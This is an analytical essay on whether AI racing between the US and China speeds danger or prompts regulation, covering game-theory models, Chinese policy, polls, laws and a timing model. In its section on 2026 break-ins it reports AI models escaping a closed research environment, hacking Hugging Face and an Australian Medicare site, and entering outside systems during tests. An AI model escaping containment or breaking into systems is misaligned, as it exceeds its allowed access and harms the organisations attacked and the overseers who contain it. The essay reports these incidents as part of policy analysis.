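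This argument is strong if leaders believe in superintelligence, but weaker if they don't. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss the idea as science fiction until they have concrete evidence, and find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. A frightening enough demonstration of AI capabilities could change policymakers' minds.

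#### A rival is racing

*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back. They consider the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about national survival would go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But the 20% depends partly on what the United States does. If American restraint reduced it to 5%, the same government would hold back.

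The disagreement is mostly about how states rank the possible outcomes. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of the two states in three versions of the game. The numbers are illustrative, and each row uses its own scale.

| Version | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
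| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, after their objections | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The last row is a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to race only if the other does. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also hold back. That threshold is low, but it depends on their view that racing alone is barely better than racing together.

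The middle row supports restraint less than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. A state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races. Their conclusion therefore also depends on the claims that cooperation brings benefits of its own and that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it makes governments feel insecure and less willing to talk, and might start a real race. Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when the United States raced to catch up with an imaginary Soviet lead in long-range missiles. But restraint is also risky, because rivals may not notice or return it, and a state that wrongly expects them to could lose everything. Katzke and Futerman answer that states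 could agree on limits and check each other's compliance. They think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look quite different from ordinary commercial AI. That difference is doubtful now that companies use the same chips and data centres to serve customers and to train their best models.

#### A lead can be kept

R1 is evidence against this premise, because a Chinese company with limited access to chips came close to a leading American model within months. Catching up is usually easier than leading, because a follower knows what works and can train its own model on the leader's answers.

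A rival government can also steal AI technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop the most capable states. Even the Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma, because China keeps up if its spies can get in and has more reason to attack if they can't.

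Supporters of racing reply that better security and tighter chip controls could preserve a lead, and that AI may help companies find and fix their security weaknesses. The best Chinese models still trail by some months, but that is much less than the large, lasting lead Aschenbrenner had in mind.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that countries would sabotage a rival's AI project if it came close to superintelligence. They would begin in secret, then move to open cyberattacks and finally, if necessary, bomb data centres. No country would try to build superintelligence, because each would know that its rivals would respond this way. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

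Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time but wouldn't last. Bombing a data centre doesn't destroy better algorithms, and as algorithms and chips improve, developers will need fewer large sites. If companies learn to stop hackers and saboteurs, missiles will be the only threat left, and a government might fire them because of a false report about what a rival was training. Still, they don't reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war.

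#### A lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner wrote that a healthy lead would let America "cash in" part of it to get safety right. For someone worried about catastrophe, this is the best argument for racing, and it follows the same logic as Bostrom's example of a developer with a year to spare. Supporters add that alignment researchers need advanced models to study and to help with the work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that a race uses up the time the lead was supposed to provide. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Testing whether a model is dangerous is also of little use if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when it is. Better alignment would still leave other dangers in place. A well-behaved AI can still serve a dictator, and diplomats need time to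 negotiate an agreement to prevent war, however good the AI is.

The plan also requires the leader to use its lead for safety. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than Red. A country that has believed for years that second place means defeat will find it hard to slow down voluntarily. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody has explained how the winner would get everyone else to accept its safety rules. The winner would have to intimidate China or overthrow its government, and hope that China didn't attack first.

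These objections don't show that the United States should ignore China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race no matter what. The case for racing is strongest in that situation, so what China is doing matters a great deal.

#### What a demonstration changes

A visible capability can strengthen the motives for both racing and restraint. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause safely or race towards superintelligence at a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far apart the states are, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain everyone is about whether superintelligence is possible.

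If both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, each pauses regardless of what the other does. If they fear losing the race more than a catastrophe, they race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, they may need to trust each other in order to pause, or the leader may pause while the weaker state races to catch up.

In this model, a demonstration encourages racing if it makes winning look more valuable, or if it makes superintelligence look achievable, because states then become more confident about what their effort will bring. A demonstration that mainly makes AI look dangerous discourages racing. ChatGPT and R1 were mostly good news about what AI could do, so they probably encouraged racing. An incident in which AI agents attack outside computers might discourage it. Roussel and colleagues think there is currently little room for a stable pause, but that this room is growing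 as people become more worried.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

In 2025 there was little public evidence that the Chinese government was racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the best models. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's main AI policy that year, the "AI Plus" initiative, aimed to get factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI.

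Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A trailing company may publish its models to win users from the leader, as Meta did with Llama. Private investors can also fund a race without state help. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, presented a roadmap to superintelligence, and the company had committed more than $53 billion to AI and cloud computing. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used Alibaba's plans to argue that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage.

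Chinese companies became more openly ambitious in 2026. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies expect AI to match people but don't take superintelligence seriously yet. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in June, reportedly because Liang wanted to match Anthropic's Mythos.

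Meanwhile the Chinese government has talked more about losing control of AI. It has released an AI safety framework which warns that AI may start to accelerate its own development, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with people's and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

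The essay is weaker evidence about policy because it may express only the journal's view and doesn't call for slowing down. A government can also hurry to build a technology it fears, as several American AI companies do. The public evidence fits a country whose companies are competing hard to catch up and whose government wants AI's economic benefits, self-sufficiency in chips and firm control. It doesn't fit a state-led race to AGI, though outsiders probably wouldn't see a secret programme in its early stages.

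### The two governments in late 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The day the summit's results came out, Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He also ruled out closer cooperation on AI with China, saying "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Within days of the summit, he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

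Aschenbrenner had argued that a lead would give America room to slow down and negotiate, but Trump treated the lead as a reason to do neither. Trump's remarks don't refute the argument in general, but they show that a government can hold a lead without intending to use it for safety.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, but the next day he said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that people should always be involved in military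 decisions that use AI.

China's account of the meeting gives few details, and neither government has announced a limit on how fast companies may develop AI. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see new US restrictions on AI chips as a threat to the improved relationship. An incident channel could still help if an AI agent from one country attacks computers in the other, because officials would have someone to call before deciding whether it was an accident or an act of war.

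## How visible capabilities bring public concern and regulation

Governments can respond to an impressive AI system by regulating it as well as by racing to match it. After ChatGPT came out, Americans became much more worried about AI, and by the end of 2023 China, the European Union, the United States and Britain had taken some action. Politicians later cancelled or delayed some of these measures. In 2026 AI systems broke into the computers of real organisations, which alarmed people again, but so far governments have mostly responded with promises rather than laws.

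### How an issue gets onto the agenda

The political scientist John Kingdon asked in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments take up some problems and ignore others that are just as serious. He thought a new law needs three things at once: a problem that people have noticed, a policy that specialists have already worked out, and a favourable political mood. He called such a moment a policy window. Windows close quickly, so people who want a change usually prepare a proposal and wait. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied events that often open these windows, such as oil spills and earthquakes. He defined these focusing events as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn about at about the same time.

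ChatGPT's release was sudden and widely noticed but did little obvious harm, so it could be a focusing event only for people who took it as a sign of something worse to come. Earlier AI rules had mostly followed actual harms or abuses. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) gives the example of a discriminatory algorithm that Britain used to sort visa applications, which provoked a public backlash.

Kingdon's theory also suggests how to judge ChatGPT's influence on a law. If the proposal already existed when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, ChatGPT may have helped the law pass but wasn't the source of the idea.

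### What happened to public opinion

The best evidence comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked American adults six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

| Date of survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
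| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The December 2022 survey began twelve days after ChatGPT's launch, when most people had not tried it, so it is a fairly good baseline. Concern then rose by 14 percentage points in less than eight months. But GPT-4, Sydney's threats and several public warnings from scientists also came in those months, so the survey can't isolate ChatGPT's effect.

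Concern then stayed level for three years while AI became far more capable. People seem to have changed their minds when they discovered what AI could do, and later progress didn't have the same effect. But the trend differed by age. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 29% in December 2022 to 42% the next summer and 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share rose from 43% to 59% and then fell to 47%.

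Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans' opinion of AI had worsened even as they used it more. Some investors blame the companies' own warnings. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker accused Amodei of turning the public against AI. Amodei blamed "a crisis of trust" instead, saying AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

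The argument that publicity reduces catastrophic risk depends partly on what people worry about, and much of their worry is about jobs. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

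But Americans also worry about control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll from late September 2026 in which 64% of adults, including 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said so of promoting innovation. However, people can call something important in a poll without giving anything up for it, and hardly anyone would say that human control doesn't matter.

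### Letters, laws and summits in 2023

#### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The boom that followed ChatGPT was clearly one reason for the letter, which described laboratories as having been in an "out-of-control race" in recent months. The institute had been publishing open letters about AI since 2015, with many of the same researchers, but none had received nearly as much attention.

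No frontier developer paused. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month that he founded xAI.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. He has also said that Google's language model PaLM impressed him because it could explain why a joke was funny. Hardly anyone outside Google had used PaLM, so Hinton might have changed his mind even if ChatGPT had never been released, but newspapers around the world probably would not have put his resignation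 on their front pages.

Scientists seem to have led the debate in Sweden too. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Their preliminary findings suggest that academics steered the debate while politicians said fairly little. They also proposed that the debate had become more concerned with risk in recent years.

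#### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* describes the proposal as essentially a product safety law. Such a law suits a system with one purpose, because regulators can assess the risks of that purpose, but it doesn't suit a language model that can draft a poem, a contract or a computer virus.

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) report in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised European legislators. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a separate set of duties for the developers of models like ChatGPT's. The member states, however, had been discussing general-purpose AI since late 2021. The draft their ministers approved on 6 December 2022 already had a section on it, which can't have been a response to ChatGPT because ChatGPT had launched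 only six days earlier.

ChatGPT probably changed how much the rules required. The ministers' draft left most of the details for later. The final Act, which the EU published in July 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models. All their developers have to document how they built them. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, counts as a possible "systemic risk". Its developer has to test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* takes this as a sign that the EU can adapt a law while still negotiating it. The EU was also lucky, because Parliament had not yet settled its position when ChatGPT appeared. If ChatGPT had appeared a year later, the Act might have been nearly finished.

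#### The Bletchley summit

In November 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a non-binding declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which tests frontier models and may be the summit's most useful result.

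The British government had already written in its 2021 national AI strategy that it took the long-term risk of misaligned AI seriously, but it did little about this until 2023. That April it gave £100 million to a taskforce on models like those behind ChatGPT, and in June Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit. This fits Kingdon's theory well, since the idea was in a government document before ChatGPT made it politically attractive.

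#### The American executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its most important rule for catastrophic risk required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No model known at the time had used that much computation, so the rule would mostly apply to later models.

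Much of the rest continued earlier work. Congress had ordered voluntary standards for managing AI risks in 2020, and the White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", mainly about discrimination and privacy, in October 2022. The reporting rule has no counterpart in the blueprint. It followed months of meetings with AI companies that began in earnest in May 2023, when the White House called in the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Even then, ChatGPT wasn't the only influence. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain.

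### What politicians undid or delayed

#### California's first bill

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to write a safety plan for any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued developers if their models caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After the legislature amended it, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

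Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company was using its model in risky settings. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His office said he had signed 17 other generative AI bills in the previous month, on subjects such as fake images. Newsom was therefore willing to regulate AI, but not yet willing to regulate frontier developers over the risk of a catastrophe that had not happened.

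#### The end of the executive order

Donald Trump had campaigned on a promise to revoke Biden's order, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had lasted less than 15 months. A president can issue an executive order much faster than Congress can pass a law, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly.

#### Lobbying with money from the boom

Money from the boom that followed ChatGPT also funded opposition to the rules. According to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, 158 organisations lobbied the federal government about AI in 2022 and more than 450 did in 2023, though not all of them opposed regulation. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favoured light rules. Supporters of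 regulation have received money from the boom too, but less of it. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

Mistral is the clearest case of a new competitor that weakened the rules. By the autumn of 2023, months after its founding, it was lobbying against strict duties for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The three governments had promising domestic companies to protect, and were more willing to listen to those companies than to Google or Microsoft. The final Act kept binding duties, but lighter ones than Parliament had wanted. OpenAI also lobbied the EU, but Time reported that it began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

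Spending against AI regulation doesn't always succeed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI for years. In December Trump tried another way, ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

#### The EU's delay

In June 2026 the EU postponed the parts of the AI Act that cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Most of these rules were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027. Those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys will follow in August 2028. The official reason was that the standards companies need to comply were not ready. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the bodies writing them had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard had come out.

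Politicians also presented the change as partly about competitiveness. But the lawyer Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU only gave itself more time.

The delay matters less for catastrophic risk than it may seem, because the rules for general-purpose models remain in force. From 2 December 2026, the same law also bans companies from offering AI systems that make nude pictures of real people without their consent, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The ban followed an outcry in January, when users were having xAI's chatbot Grok undress women and children in photographs.

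### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies admitted that their AI systems had attacked real organisations. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the incident that worried Amodei. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, and Kahn reported in mid-August that some of its largest runs were still on hold. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems during tests, and Meta reported one. In September, it came out that an OpenAI agent had also broken into an Australian government website for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

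These events fit Birkland's definition much better than ChatGPT does. They were sudden, they had victims, and they suggested that something worse could happen.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The companies should also make sure their models do not hack other systems, a clause that seems to be mainly a response to the summer's incidents.

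The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't limit how fast the companies may develop AI, and on the day they signed it OpenAI presented new products designed to make AI more independent. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the text leaves room for later laws. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, welcomed it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

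Sacks argued in August that a federal AI regulator would make developers wait for approval of their models and handicap the United States against China. He also accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei answers that the company favours rules that exempt smaller developers. Kahn adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety laws. The restaurant comparison is a fair reply to the claim that regulation kills competition. It is a weaker reply to the worry about speed, because delays in approving restaurants don't give China an advantage.

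#### The state laws

Three American states have passed binding laws about catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, a milder successor to the bill that Newsom vetoed, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies, protects employees who report dangers, and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to report incidents within 72 hours and can be fined $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028.

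These laws are better seen as a late result of the concern that began in 2023. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the Illinois governor signed that state's law in July 2026. The laws can't be credited to the break-ins, because most of those incidents weren't public yet. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 follows much of it.

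None of the three laws limits speed. A company that publishes its policy and reports its accidents may train whatever it likes.

#### The midterm elections

AI was an issue in the elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress, but it wasn't one of the main ones. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran mattered most to voters. Neither party had an obvious advantage on AI. In the September poll that Labow describes, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the subject, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

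The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), found that AI seems to have decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly, and groups that favoured safety did well. Transformer thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely. Trump would still have to sign it, and he opposes slowing AI down, even though 67% of adults in the September poll disapproved of his handling of AI.

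#### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham's stated reason was that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction.

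The compact is still a proposal. Burnham has suggested that it should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. If the negotiations are slow, the compact could delay binding rules in Britain.

### Whether people respond to capability or harm

In 2023, the capabilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4 were enough to worry the public, lead scientists to sign letters and bring governments to a summit, although neither model had done anything catastrophic. But most government action on catastrophic risk that year was voluntary, temporary or slow to take effect. Rules about harms that people had already suffered passed more easily, as Newsom's 17 bills and the EU's ban on fake nudes show. Because the victims were so visible, the EU could include the ban even in a law meant to lighten regulation.

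The break-ins don't fit neatly on either side. They did little damage and frightened people largely because of the ability they revealed. It is also hard to know how much they changed public opinion, because Pew's latest survey ended just before July and Labow gives no earlier result for the question about speed.

Voters have been most effective against data centres. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found that seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data centre near them, and 48% would strongly oppose one. According to International Business Times' *Americans Are Mostly Fearful, Not Excited, By AI Development, New Poll Shows* (2026), New York's Democratic governor stopped new large data centres in July while the state wrote standards for them, and in September the Republican governor of Texas paused permits until an audit of the centres' effects on electricity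 and water.

These pauses might slow AI development more than any of the AI laws do, because developers need the computing power. But they come from the boom's side effects, not from fear of AI itself. Companies can build in other states or abroad instead, and a governor can lift a pause as soon as the power grid can handle the demand, however dangerous the models are by then.

### How fast money and law respond

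The table compares how long money and law took to respond to four events.

| Event | First large investment | First binding rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 8 weeks (Microsoft's $10 billion for OpenAI) | 8½ months (China's rules on generative AI) |
| Grok's fake nudes, January 2026 | None in response | 11 months (EU ban) |
| Preview of Anthropic's Mythos, April 2026 | About 2 months ($7.4 billion for DeepSeek) | None clearly in response |
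| AI break-ins, summer 2026 | None in response | None yet; voluntary accord within about 3 months |

Investors responded faster than lawmakers to both impressive products, and harm did not deter them. On the day of the accord, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding.

The first row exaggerates the difference a little, because Microsoft and OpenAI were already talking before ChatGPT's launch. If that investment doesn't count, the next clear sign is the jump in Nvidia's sales in the spring of 2023, only a few months before China's rules. But those rules mostly covered what chatbots may say, and rules aimed at catastrophic risk took much longer.

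| Measure | In force | Months after ChatGPT | Aimed at catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's privacy regulator blocks ChatGPT for four weeks | March 2023 | 4 | No |
| China's rules on generative AI | August 2023 | 8½ | No |
| American reporting rule for very large models | January 2024 (revoked January 2025) | 14 | Yes |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 32 | Partly |
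| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 37 | Yes |
| Fines under the EU rules for general-purpose models | August 2026 | 44 | Partly |

A board of directors can approve an investment in an afternoon, while a law must be drafted and passed, and usually gives companies time to prepare. But a large data centre takes about two years to build, and most of the big technology companies began building much faster only in 2024, so the American reporting rule took effect before most of the new computing power was available. If the rule had survived, the law would not have been so far behind the investment.

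Officials moved fastest where they already had the authority to act. Italy's regulator used an existing privacy law, and Biden relied on a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, without waiting for Congress. A legislature that wants a quick response to the next surprise could therefore give a regulator powers in advance, as the EU has partly done by letting its AI Office supervise general-purpose models.

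## Whether the response outweighs the acceleration

ChatGPT probably made dangerous AI arrive sooner, but it also made the public and lawmakers start preparing sooner. Whether this gave them more or less time to prepare depends on which date moved further.

### Comparing the two dates

Suppose an event brings dangerous AI forward by *a* weeks and brings the start of the public response forward by *d* weeks. The time to prepare then changes by *d* − *a* weeks, so the event helps only if *d* is larger than *a*. Nobody can measure either number, so the calculation is only an illustration.

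If GPT-4 would have gotten the public's attention anyway, *d* is about 15 weeks. With Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks for *a*, ChatGPT added 11 to 14 weeks of preparation. With Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks, the result ranges from a gain of seven weeks to a loss of one. The loss is hard to defend, though, because in that case GPT-4 would probably have gotten investors' attention too, and then *a* shouldn't be more than about 15 weeks either.

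This calculation makes ChatGPT's effect look better than it was, because many people preparing for dangerous AI weren't waiting for public alarm. Alignment researchers were already at work in 2022, so an earlier alarm didn't move their starting date, and they lost all *a* weeks. If a share *s* of useful preparation depends on public alarm, the average change is *s* × *d* − *a*. The table shows it in weeks when *d* is 15.

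| *a* | All preparation depends on alarm | Half of it does | A fifth of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | +14 | +6.5 | +2 |
| 4 weeks | +11 | +3.5 | −1 |
| 8 weeks | +7 | −0.5 | −5 |
| 16 weeks | −1 | −8.5 | −13 |

Fifteen weeks may also be too high for *d*. In January 2023, more than a month after ChatGPT's release, the editors of the magazine Asterisk thought their biggest task would be convincing anyone outside a small community that AI was risky. They noticed a change only in the following months, when Sydney and GPT-4 appeared. The pause letter came eight days after GPT-4. If GPT-4 would have caused nearly as much alarm without ChatGPT, *d* could be as low as five weeks. ChatGPT would then have helped only if *a* was less than five weeks, or less than two and a half if half of all preparation depends on alarm. But GPT-4 might have had a much smaller audience if ChatGPT had not come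 first.

Legislatures also work to their own schedules, so a few weeks can matter a great deal or not at all. The European Parliament voted for its rules on general-purpose models in June 2023, three months after GPT-4 came out, so alarm that began in March might still have influenced the vote.

These numbers are so small and uncertain that ChatGPT could easily have lengthened or shortened the time to prepare by a few weeks. Its effects on how people used that time may matter more.

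### What the comparison leaves out

More competitors are harmful even if the time to prepare stays the same, because developers may not dare to use that time. The investment boom also paid for lobbying against AI rules, so lawmakers who started work on those rules sooner faced better-funded opponents.

On the other side, some safety research needs strong models. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), a LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that most alignment research from before language models would have been a dead end because it rested on wrong assumptions about how AI would work. Another suggested counting "preparation time" only from the point where researchers can make real technical progress. By that measure, building language models sooner would make preparation time begin sooner, as well as bringing the danger closer.

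That is a better defence of building GPT-3 than of launching ChatGPT. Another commenter pointed out that safety researchers were already doing good work on text-davinci-002, which the public hardly knew about. Stronger models would have helped them, but not necessarily soon. Shortly before GPT-4 came out, the blogger Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that the alignment researchers he had talked to already had as much work as they could handle with existing models.

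The quality of the response also varies. Concern about AI can lead people to build more of it, as it did when OpenAI's founders set out to rival Google. Grace is more hopeful about regulation, arguing that officials can slow AI down without understanding it, since badly designed rules usually slow things anyway. But California, New York and Illinois have passed rules that don't limit the speed of development. Passing such rules early gives people better information about the danger but doesn't give them more time.

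### Whether the alarm would have come at the same capability

A more serious objection is that people become alarmed when AI reaches a certain level of capability, whatever the date. A participant in the LessWrong discussion quoted this argument from a private Slack conversation. If OpenAI had not released GPT-4, and all later AI had developed more slowly because there was less of a race, something would still have scared the public eventually. That would have happened later, but with just as much time left before dangerous AI. In the simple model, *d* equals *a*, so an early release gains no time to prepare and still makes the race worse.

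If the argument is right, the harm may be greater than it implies. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive four years after the alarm without a race. If a race makes progress 5% faster, people lose about ten weeks of preparation, and legislators can't speed up their work to match.

#### Does alarm depend only on capability?

ChatGPT's launch suggests that the public mostly notices AI capabilities once they appear in a widely available product. Developers had access to most of ChatGPT's abilities months before the launch, and hardly anyone else noticed. Google's PaLM was probably the most powerful language model in the world for a time, but Google didn't release it as a product. If companies keep their best models to themselves, the public may become alarmed only when AI is much closer to being dangerous.

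The participant who quoted the Slack argument replied instead that Google and others were probably about six months from releasing their own chatbots, but that without ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4 in quick succession, people might have got used to AI gradually and never become alarmed. The Pew surveys fit this fairly well, since concern rose sharply only in 2023, when AI took people by surprise. But if the quick succession of launches caused the alarm, then the race caused some of it, and the alarm would have been hard to get without the race.

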